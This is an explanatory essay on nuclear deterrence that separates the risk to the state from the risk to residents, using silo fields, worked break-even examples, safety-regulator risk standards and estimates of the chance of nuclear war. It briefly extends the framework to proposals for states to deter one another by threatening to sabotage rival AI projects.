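# Deterrence and the Risk to Individuals, from Nuclear Weapons to Threats of AI Sabotage

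## Deterrence and whose safety it is meant to secure

Deterrence means trying to stop someone from doing something by convincing them beforehand that it will do them more harm than good or that it will fail. Police and tax authorities practice it every day, but the word is mostly associated with the study of war and, since 1945, with nuclear weapons. Governments defend nuclear deterrence on grounds of national security, which covers several things, including the survival of the state and the survival of its people. A policy can serve one of these better than another.

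The missile fields of the American interior are a clear example. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) there, in underground concrete silos spread over Colorado, Wyoming, Nebraska, Montana and North Dakota. The missiles can reach targets across Europe and Asia in less than an hour. The silos are wearing out, and the Air Force plans to replace all 450 of its silos, one for one, with new ones for a successor missile called Sentinel (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). It is also considering reactivating a field in north-central Montana, roughly the size of Rhode Island, where crews filled 50 silos with dirt and gravel more than a decade ago (Hudson, 2026, *Air Force eyes reactivation of dormant Montana missile field*).

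Missile silos cannot move, and any serious enemy knows where each one is. The Air Force presented this weakness as an advantage. In 1978 its chief of staff, General Lew Allen, described the silos as "a great sponge" that would soak up Soviet warheads. James Mattis made the same case at a Senate hearing in January 2017, before becoming defense secretary. *Mattis enthusiastic on ICBMs, tepid on nuclear cruise missile* (Defense News, 2017) quoted him as saying that an enemy would have to commit "two, three, four weapons" to be sure of destroying each missile. An attack on all 450 silos would take 900 warheads at two per silo and 1,800 at four, more than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed Russia while it was in force. Few governments would start a war that required so many warheads.

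The silos that make up the sponge put the people living near them at greater risk if an attack comes. To destroy a missile underground, a warhead has to explode close to the surface, where the fireball sucks up soil, mixes it with radioactive debris and lifts it miles into the air. Wind then carries the mixture hundreds of miles. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton University simulated an attack on the silos for every day of 2021 and found an average of 1.4 million deaths from radiation, as reported in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*. New Town, North Dakota, on the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation, has 14 silos within 20 miles. In an attack, its residents are much more likely to die than they would be without those silos. If the silos prevent the attack, the residents benefit along with everybody else. Whether the silos make them safer overall depends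 on how much the silos reduce the chance of an attack and how much they raise the residents' chance of dying in one, and the general's speech about the sponge includes neither figure.

Under the plan for Montana, if the total stays at 450, each silo reactivated in the dormant field would mean one fewer active silo in some other county. The country would be as hard to attack as before, but the danger would move from one set of families to another.

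### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening severe harm in return. NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, relies on it. A country that invaded Poland might win the battle for Warsaw and then suffer American nuclear strikes on its own soil, and the prospect of those strikes is supposed to prevent the invasion. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A state that lines its border with mines and dug-in troops threatens nobody's homeland, but an invader may conclude that an attack would fail. The missile fields do some of both, because the missiles threaten punishment and the number of silos makes it unlikely that a surprise attack could disarm the country.

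In *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, the German political scientist Peter Rudolf explains that deterrence works on an opponent's intentions, whereas defense limits one's own losses if the opponent attacks anyway. The difference matters most to ordinary people if deterrence fails. Troops on a border can still hold back some of an invasion they failed to prevent, but a Minuteman missile cannot intercept an incoming warhead. It can only destroy a target on the other side of the world. Before nuclear weapons, the same army provided both deterrence and defense. Long-range nuclear missiles and bombers partly separated the two, so a state could be very good at deterring an attack and nearly helpless to defend against one.

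Nuclear threats also work because both sides fear events that neither could control. Rudolf describes an older view of deterrence as a competition in risk-taking, in which a state shows that it is willing to take steps that might end in catastrophe and counts on the other side to back down first. On this view, the danger to civilians is part of what deters, so a plan that removed it would weaken the threat. Rudolf finds a contradiction in the case for limited nuclear strikes. Its supporters hold that a state could use nuclear weapons in a controlled and morally tolerable way, but also that deterrence works because nobody can be sure of controlling them.

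### Second strikes and mutual destruction

A threat of punishment deters little if a first strike can destroy the weapons that would carry it out. Strategists therefore care about the second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with five warheads on every missile, and two warheads have a 95 percent chance of destroying one silo. The side that shoots first can fire 40 missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy silo, and leave its rival with about five missiles while keeping 60. Each government then has a reason to shoot first in a crisis and knows that the other does too.

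With one warhead on each missile, the side that strikes first instead ends up worse off. If it fired all 100 of its missiles, it could hit only 50 silos, and would face about 52 surviving missiles with none of its own left. The United States now loads a single warhead on each of its Minuteman missiles. Submarines make a first strike even less tempting, since an attacker can rarely find them at sea.

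Mutual assured destruction (MAD) means that each side can destroy the other even after suffering the first attack. If a Soviet leader in the 1980s had destroyed every missile silo in Montana, missiles from American submarines would still have destroyed Moscow. An American president who struck first faced the same kind of retaliation. Rudolf has no doubt that this threat moderated both governments' behavior in crises. But each also feared that the other might strike first if a crisis grew bad enough.

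No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is strong evidence for the view that deterrence protects populations and not only states. Senator Angus King said at a Senate hearing that the whole idea of such weapons is that nobody ever uses them, and that nuclear deterrence had worked for "75, 80 years", according to a transcript published by U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Hundreds of millions of people who would have been in danger in a war between the great powers have lived through that period, including everyone in New Town. This record cannot show how much the weapons did to prevent such a war, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without them.

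Counterforce targeting means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, while countervalue targeting means aiming them at other things the enemy values, above all its cities. An attack on the missile fields would be purely counterforce, but the fallout would still kill civilians.

### What "national security" can protect

When a war does not happen, a country's territory, government, armed forces and people all survive, so defenders of deterrence seldom need to say which of them they mean. But the four are not equally safe under the plans for what to do if deterrence fails, or equally exposed to the risks that a government accepts to make its threats believable.

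Territory is the oldest of the four. Rudolf describes a scenario that worries NATO planners, in which Russia quickly occupies part of an eastern member state, then threatens or carries out a small nuclear strike to stop the alliance from retaking the land. If NATO responded with its own nuclear weapons, it might recover the land but kill many of the people it was trying to free.

The survival of a government, or of the state as a legal and political body, is a separate matter. Russia's published doctrine suggests that it might use nuclear weapons if the existence of the state were under threat. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, found that nuclear threats and nuclear use would generally break the laws of war, but it could not reach a definite conclusion for the extreme case in which a state's very survival was at stake. A state can survive the deaths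 of a large part of its population, as long as its government still has people to govern. People can also survive their government's loss of control over the country. Norway's government fled to London in 1940, and most Norwegians lived through the occupation. But the survival of the state is not a concern for officials alone, because losing a state can be among the most dangerous things that happen to a person. Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the same war.

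Protecting the armed forces can serve deterrence's other aims or work against them. The United States keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that a president who receives warning of an attack can fire them before they are destroyed. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues in *America's Strategic Deterrent* that this readiness makes everyone safer, because an enemy can never be confident of destroying the missiles in the ground and so has no incentive to try. Philippe argues the opposite in *Scientific American*, calling the silo missiles the most destabilizing part of the American arsenal. They disagree about which danger is greater. The readiness helps against an enemy who calculates before attacking, which is the danger Heritage considers. Philippe is concerned about false alarms, several of which occurred during the Cold War. If a president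 believed one and launched the missiles, Russia would almost certainly reply with its own.

Plans for deterrence often put the safety of ordinary people last. The part of American targeting policy that most directly promises to save American lives after deterrence has failed is "damage limitation", which means destroying enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy, wants to give it less emphasis. That could leave Americans more exposed in a war, but it could also make the war less likely, since a rival that fears losing its missiles in their silos has a motive to fire them early. Whether Colby's change is good for "security" depends on which of these effects is larger, and for whom.

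The people deterrence protects may not live in the country that runs the risk. Under extended deterrence, the United States uses its nuclear threat to protect allies in Europe and Asia, so a family in Wyoming faces some danger for the sake of families in Warsaw and Seoul.

### From missiles to AI projects

Some strategists now want to apply deterrence to the development of artificial intelligence because they are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might be able to dominate all the others, and a state that built it carelessly might lose control of it, with effects beyond its own borders. Rival governments would therefore have a motive to stop such a project before it succeeded. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid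 for AI dominance. Its supporters present it as a way to protect other countries from both dangers. But a government that gains security from such a threat may be putting people who live near data centers, and the customers who rely on them, at risk.

### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone assessing a deterrence policy, whether it concerns missiles or AI, can work through six questions.

1. **How large is each risk?** The yearly chance that a state falls or has to submit to a rival needs its own estimate, separate from the yearly chance that a given person dies.

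2. **How often does the threat fail?** Eight decades without nuclear war fit a very reliable system, and they also fit a less reliable one that has been lucky.

3. **Who lives near the targets?** For the American silos the answer includes people in Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba and Ontario, who live under another government.

4. **Who has shelter?** Philippe's estimates assume that people get warning and can stay indoors for at least four days. Without adequate shelter, the toll could double.

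5. **Who decided?** About 300 people attended the Air Force's meetings and webinars on its 2023 environmental review of Sentinel, and 24 of them commented, according to *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, a project of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security and Columbia's Brown Institute for Media Innovation. The review did not discuss the risks of an attack on the silos. On October 9, 2026 the Air Force opened another 30 days of public comment, this time on its revised plans, as Collier (2026) reported in *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana*.

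6. **What would happen without the threat?** This is the baseline, and it is easy to choose badly. If the United States closed its silos tomorrow it would still have its submarines and bombers, so the fair comparison is with a country that keeps those and gives up the silos. The silos earn credit only for the attacks that the rest of the arsenal would have failed to deter.

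## Stating the risk to the state and the risk to a person separately

An assessment of a deterrence policy starts with a list of the wars that might happen with the policy and without it, and a yearly chance for each. Adding up the chances of the wars that would destroy, conquer or coerce the state gives the institutional risk. The individual risk, meaning the yearly chance that a given person is killed, needs one more number for each war, which is the share of the population it would kill:

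individual risk = (yearly chance of war A × share of people it kills) + (yearly chance of war B × share of people it kills) + the same for every other kind of war

If a war has a 1 percent chance of starting in a given year and would kill 2 percent of the population, it adds 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000, to an average resident's yearly risk of death.

The risk to the state and the risk to a person can move in opposite directions because wars differ in the share of the population they kill. A short war that ends in surrender and a nuclear war that leaves the country in ruins each count as one defeat for the state, but the nuclear war may be hundreds of times as dangerous for a resident.

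### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country of 50 million people has no nuclear weapons, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a stronger neighbor will invade it. The war would be short, the country would lose, and 0.1 percent of its people would die.

The country then builds a nuclear deterrent. The chance of the short war falls to 0.1 percent a year, but the country now also faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 30 percent of its population. The example assumes that the nuclear war would also end the state, which is a reasonable guess. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) thinks it highly doubtful that the United States would keep functioning as a constitutional republic after even a relatively limited nuclear attack.

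The risk to the state falls fivefold, from 1 percent to 0.2 percent a year, but a resident's risk of being killed rises about thirtyfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 30 in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on the kind of war the deterrent prevents. Suppose the neighbor would instead wage a long war that kills 3 percent of the population, and that the deterrent again cuts the yearly chance of war to 0.1 percent, this time from 2 percent. Then the risk to the state and the risk to a person both fall.

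| | Short war, no deterrent | Short war, with deterrent | Long war, no deterrent | Long war, with deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the conventional war | 1% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share of people it kills | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war (kills 30%) | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Institutional risk per year | 1% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 100,000 | 30 in 100,000 | 60 in 100,000 | 33 in 100,000 |
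| Average deaths per year | 500 | 15,050 | 30,000 | 16,500 |

Neither of the invented conventional wars is far-fetched. In the Second World War, Norway lost roughly a third of a percent of its people, and Poland lost about a sixth, a much larger share than in either invented war.

### The break-even chance of nuclear war

Instead of guessing the chance of nuclear war, an assessor can ask how high it could be before the deterrent stopped protecting residents. The deterrent takes away some risk by making the conventional war less likely and adds some by making a nuclear war possible. The two are equal when

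break-even chance of nuclear war = (fall in the yearly chance of the conventional war × share of people it kills) ÷ share of people a nuclear war kills

The deterrent lowers the chance of the short war by 0.9 percentage points. Multiplying that by the 0.1 percent who would die gives 9 in a million, and dividing by 30 percent gives 0.003 percent a year, or about one nuclear war in 33,000 years. If nuclear war is more likely than that, residents are worse off with the deterrent. For the long war, the same calculation (1.9 percent × 3 percent ÷ 30 percent) gives 0.19 percent a year, or about one nuclear war in 500 years.

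The state's break-even is much higher than a resident's, because a defeat counts the same for the state however many people die in it. The deterrent makes the state safer as long as the yearly chance of nuclear war stays below 0.9 percent in the short-war case and 1.9 percent in the long-war case. If the country fears a short war and the chance of nuclear war is between 0.003 and 0.9 percent a year, the deterrent makes the state more secure but its residents less safe. In the long-war case, the same is true between 0.19 and 1.9 percent. If the invader would kill a sixth of the population, as in Poland, a deterrent that cut the chance of invasion from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would have a break-even of 0.5 percent for residents, not far below the state's 0.9 percent.

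According to *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), supporters credit nuclear deterrence with saving countless lives by preventing great-power wars, while opponents warn that a breakdown could kill millions. Both can be right, because supporters are talking about the wars avoided and opponents about the share of people a nuclear war would kill. Weighing the claims against each other also requires the chance of nuclear war, which experts estimate at anywhere from near zero to near certainty.

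In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) used a break-even of this kind to argue against deterrence. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided nuclear attack on a United States that had given up its nuclear weapons. Deterrence would then save lives only if it made nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely than disarmament would, and Lackey did not believe that it did. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on a ratio of two chances that nobody has measured. The comparison also counts only deaths from nuclear war. Anyone who thinks that the American arsenal prevents large conventional wars as well would add those deaths to the expected toll of disarming, so deterrence could save lives with a smaller reduction in the chance of nuclear war.

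The formula also shows why cutting arsenals does not automatically make people safer. Scouras points out that a smaller nuclear war might be more likely. Suppose cuts reduced the share of residents killed in a nuclear war from 30 percent to 15 percent. Residents would be safer only if the chance of nuclear war less than doubled. If the smaller arsenal also made the conventional war more likely, they would gain less safety or even be in more danger than before.

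### How safety regulators state the same risks

Safety regulators have worked with small yearly chances of death for decades, mostly for factories, railways and power stations. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts these risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death is unacceptable, normally whatever the benefits, if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable if those who run the activity keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. "Tolerable" here means that society will live with a risk to secure some benefit, though HSE adds that not everyone will agree to it. HSE still relies on this framework, and its principles have not changed.

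Regulators can be stricter about new risks than about old ones. HSE generally advises against building houses near a chemical plant where the yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million. European practice has converged on about 1 in a million for the general public, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009). For comparison, TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* puts a young man's yearly chance of dying in traffic at about 1 in 10,000 and a mountain climber's chance of dying on a mountain at about 1 in 100.

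In the short-war example, the deterrent raises a resident's risk from well inside HSE's tolerable band to three times its limit for the public. The long war is harder to judge by that limit, because a resident is over it either way, at 6 in 10,000 without the deterrent and 3.3 in 10,000 with it. A regulator who banned the deterrent for exceeding the limit would nearly double each resident's risk. HSE designed its limits for activities that add danger to ordinary life, and it notes that what people will tolerate may differ in peace and war. Its treatment of electricity suggests a better test, which is whether something saves more lives than it takes. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year in Britain, but it saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. Deterrence would pass the same test if the wars it prevents would kill more people than the wars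 it makes possible.

HSE also regulates societal risk, the chance of events that kill many people at once. Engineers draw it as an FN curve, a graph of how often an event kills N or more people. For a single major industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit even a burst dam or a crowded stadium, so it can hardly decide a question about war. The curve is still useful because it can show when a deterrent makes smaller wars less likely but an enormous one more likely. In the short-war example, the deterrent cuts the yearly chance of a war that kills at least 50,000 people from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and raises the chance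 of one that kills 15 million from zero to 0.1 percent.

People disagree about whether that exchange is worse than the average deaths suggest. Lackey imagines a dictator who offers 100 prisoners a choice between two procedures. He can draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or he can draw a number and, with a 1 percent chance, execute all 100. Each prisoner has a 1 percent chance of dying either way, so the individual risk is the same and a prisoner has little reason to prefer one procedure. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the planet, applies the ordinary principle that rational people avoid large losses and concludes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one. A war that killed 30 percent of a population would also destroy much of what the survivors depend on, including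 hospitals and food supplies. Reporting only the average deaths takes a side in this dispute, which is a good reason to show the curve alongside the individual risk.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to leave out the baseline. In 1957 Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons, proposed that average yearly deaths from accidental nuclear explosions should be no higher than American deaths from natural disasters. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, applied this standard to full-scale nuclear war and found that its chance could be no higher than about 0.0005 percent a year. The standard makes sense for accidental explosions, which benefit nobody, but applying it to deterrence leaves out the wars that the weapons may prevent. In the long-war example, a deterrent that carried a 0.05 percent yearly chance of nuclear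 war would exceed Hellman's limit a hundredfold but would cut a resident's risk by 70 percent. Hellman has also compared living under nuclear deterrence to living among hundreds or thousands of nuclear power plants. This comparison conveys the danger that deterrence adds, but it too leaves out any danger that deterrence removes.

Defenders of deterrence make the opposite mistake when they use the past as the baseline. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included a chart of war deaths since 1600 as a share of world population, with a steep drop after 1945. *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the chart and attributes much of the drop to how the chart groups years. Each bar before 1900 covers a century, while later bars cover shorter periods. If wars had killed a steady 0.02 percent of humanity every year, a hundred-year bar would show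 2 percent and a fifty-year bar 1 percent. With the grouping corrected, the share of people killed in war since 1945 is similar to that in many earlier periods. This isn't evidence against deterrence, because a chart of past wars can't show how many people would have died since 1945 without it.

An average can hide much higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s the yearly chance of dying from a gas accident, averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a much higher risk. To account for such differences, HSE calculates the risk to a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard. Near a nuclear power station, for instance, that might be a child who is always in the nearest house, or someone who eats large amounts of the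 local food most likely to be contaminated.

The same method works for missile fields. Suppose that 1 percent of the country's people live near its silos and that 90 percent of them would die in a nuclear war. The national average chance of dying in such a war could still be 30 percent. In the long-war example, the deterrent lowers the average resident's yearly risk from 60 to 33 in 100,000 but raises the risk for someone near the silos from 60 to 93.

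Counting only a country's own citizens has a similar effect on a larger scale. When Lackey wrote, the five countries that practiced nuclear deterrence held 33 percent of the world's population. Suppose that fallout and hunger from a nuclear war would kill 5 percent of the people in a distant country that faces no invasion. If the deterrent creates a 0.1 percent chance of such a war each year, it adds 5 in 100,000 to each person's yearly risk of death without removing any other risk. Lackey draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that it is fair to impose a risk on others only if they impose a similar one in return, which countries without nuclear weapons cannot do. Counting everyone could also favor deterrence. Large conventional wars kill people far from the fighting, as in the Bengal famine of 1943, so foreigners may gain from a deterrent that prevents one.

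A yearly figure also makes it easy to forget people who are not yet born. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war comes to about 10 percent over a century and 39 percent over five centuries. Scouras notes that even a very low yearly chance, if it never falls, makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually. He sees no credible scenario in which nuclear war kills everyone, but he thinks it could set civilization back by centuries, an enormous loss to later generations. But conquest can also last for generations, so an assessor who counts the long-term effects of nuclear war should also count those of conquest.

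The last error is to treat deaths as the only harm of conquest, and it probably does the most to hide the case for deterrence. Surveys in Ukraine offer evidence of how people under attack see conquest. In July 2022 researchers surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians, and 79 percent opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, regardless of the deaths or nuclear risk involved, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Muller Crepon, 2026) repeated the study with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25 and found that the resistance to concessions had lasted.

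An assessor can include this cost by asking what chance of death a person would accept to avoid living under occupation. In the short-war example, the deterrent makes a person better off if they would accept more than about 3.5 percent, even if the survivors of a nuclear war would lose their country too, and worse off if they would accept less. People in Cold War debates called this a choice between "red" and "dead", and McMahan (1986) describes how a person who would rather be red might favor a policy that made Soviet domination more likely in order to make nuclear war less likely. The answer differs from person to person, and many of the Ukrainians in these surveys seemed unwilling to make such a trade whatever the rate. It is therefore better to count only deaths in the individual risk and state the chance of conquest next to it, so that people can weigh the two themselves.

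## Estimating how often nuclear deterrence fails and what it costs while it holds

The risk formula uses the yearly chance of nuclear war, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers have estimated it by counting the years without a nuclear war, studying near misses, multiplying the chances along a chain of events and asking forecasters. Most estimates fall between 0.01 percent and 3 percent a year. In the long-war example, residents were safer with the deterrent only if the yearly chance was below 0.19 percent, so the choice of estimate can change the conclusion about whether a deterrent protects people.

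### Counting the quiet years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, p, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be (1 − p)^81. That falls to about 5 percent when p reaches 3.7 percent, so a statistician can rule out anything higher with 95 percent confidence. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of years.)

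Any rate below the bound is also consistent with the record. At 1 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a failure is 44 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 92 percent. The bound also depends on when the count starts. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts it in 1955, when both superpowers had sizable arsenals, which leaves 71 years and raises the bound to 4.2 percent.

The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, but the danger varied. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounts for more than 10 percent of all the risk in the 66 years he considers, though it makes up only 0.13 percent of the time. At 10 percent, that month would have been nearly 80 times as dangerous as an average one.

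The years are not independent either. A war such as the one in Ukraine can keep the danger high for several years in a row, while a bad scare can make later years safer, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. So 81 years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than 81 independent trials would be. If nearly all the danger came from three crises as bad as 1962, there were in effect only three trials. Surviving all three is compatible, at the same 95 percent confidence, with a chance of war as high as 63 percent in each.

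The average risk over past years is also a poor guide to the risk in the next one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that in the fall of 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states (Bunn, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2026).

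### Near misses

Hellman compares each year to a toss of a coin that has always landed on tails. We can learn more from a toss if the coin teetered on its edge before falling, so he looks for the years with near misses.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite signaled that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before. But Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

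The other case happened on October 27, 1962, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers found a Soviet submarine near their blockade line and dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the temperature inside had passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit. According to a crew member, the captain believed a world war might already have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo. Other officers talked him out of it, and he surfaced.

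One could read these events as proof that the safeguards work. Petrov was not the last barrier, since his superiors could also have waited for the radars. The American warning system also has a good record of filtering out errors. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that from 1977 to 1983 the system produced 999 alerts serious enough for its operators to hold a conference. Six led to a second, more serious conference, and none is known to have reached the third level, at which the president decides whether to launch. The paper identifies only one false alarm in any country that got that far. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response before deciding against it.

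But the filter weakens in a crisis. The American command gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and if any two indicated an attack, it had high confidence that one was under way. In a crisis the intelligence may already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. The false alarm of 1983 would have been far more dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

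The submarine had even less protection, if the crew member's account is right, because the outcome depended on an argument among a few exhausted men. Hellman suggests there was around a 25 percent chance that the captain would have used the torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. Two opinions cannot support a figure that precise. Still, a near miss is reasonable evidence of danger to the extent that a small change, such as a different officer on board, could have led to disaster.

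### Multiplying along a chain of events

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps, some of which have happened before. Hellman's example is the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tire hit debris and burst, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. Concorde's tires had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tire failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied the first two steps could have seen the danger before the crash.

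In 2008 Hellman used this method on one route to nuclear war, a new crisis over Cuba. He explains the steps in plain words in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students:

1. Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis. He counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year.
2. It becomes a crisis. One of the three did, which gives a 2 percent yearly chance of a crisis.
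3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon. He put this at 10 to 50 percent.
4. A full-scale nuclear war follows, again with a chance of 10 to 50 percent.

Multiplying the estimates for each step gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start.

The third step is the hardest to defend. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were about 1 in 100. Hellman discounts the optimists because they did not know about the submarine's torpedo or the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops in Cuba had to repel an invasion. That is a good reason to distrust their confidence, but it is not a basis for a better estimate. Using Bundy's 1 percent lowers the bottom of the range to 0.002 percent.

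Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, prefers a shorter argument that the yearly chance of nuclear war is about 1 percent, by which he means 0.3 to 3 percent. A 10 percent chance is almost certainly too high, since the odds of surviving 60 years would then be less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because the world could then expect to continue its present policies for about 1,000 years before a nuclear war. Unlike the arithmetic against 10 percent, this last step relies on intuition, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits 0.1 percent better than 1 percent.

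Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that a false alarm would start a war between the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that one reaches a national leader and the chance that the leader then launches, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median was 0.9 percent and the mean was 2 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

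Nobody has data on how often leaders would launch in response to an alarm. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the known cases. After one alarm that reached a leader and led to no launch, the average probability is one in three, which seems high for a decision likely to destroy the leader's own country. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this method suits ranges better than single estimates, and they warn that the model may understate the danger because it leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

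The model is more useful for comparing safety measures, since an error in the chance of launching would affect every option. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If each country instead took its forces off alert half the time, without letting the other see when, the median would fall to 0.5 percent. These measures were chosen because they seemed unlikely to weaken deterrence.

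### Asking forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of experts on this question, by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Members of the public, in a shorter survey, said 10 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, those answers come to about 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year.

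Respondents with high estimates pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and the deterrent effect of mutual destruction, and some doubted that a nuclear war would involve enough attacks on cities to kill 10 million people. About 15 percent of participants said that an accidental nuclear explosion would lower their forecast, because it might shock governments into taking more care.

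Expert estimates of nuclear risk depend as much on the question as on who answers it. In 2005, the median forecast of 79 security experts was equivalent to a 2.2 percent chance per year of a nuclear attack of any kind, and most of them expected terrorists to carry it out. In 2022, a dozen specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.1 percent per year.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within six months, and nobody can check their skill at predicting nuclear war over 20 years. Median forecasts also hide huge disagreements. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London during the next month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. At three Carnegie Endowment workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and forecasters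 estimated how hypothetical crises might escalate. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. The organizers attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate, and found that expertise made no difference to the answers.

In October 2026 a Lancet commission of 37 experts placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to human health (Benton 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). The commission compared threats by how many years of healthy life people could lose to them, a measure that combines how likely a war is with how many people it would harm.

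| Method | Kind of war | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 81 quiet years | Any nuclear war | Up to 3.7% |
| Hellman's chain of events | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues' model | U.S.-Russian war after a false alarm | Median 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Specialists in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | Median 0.25% (middle half 0.05% to 1%) |
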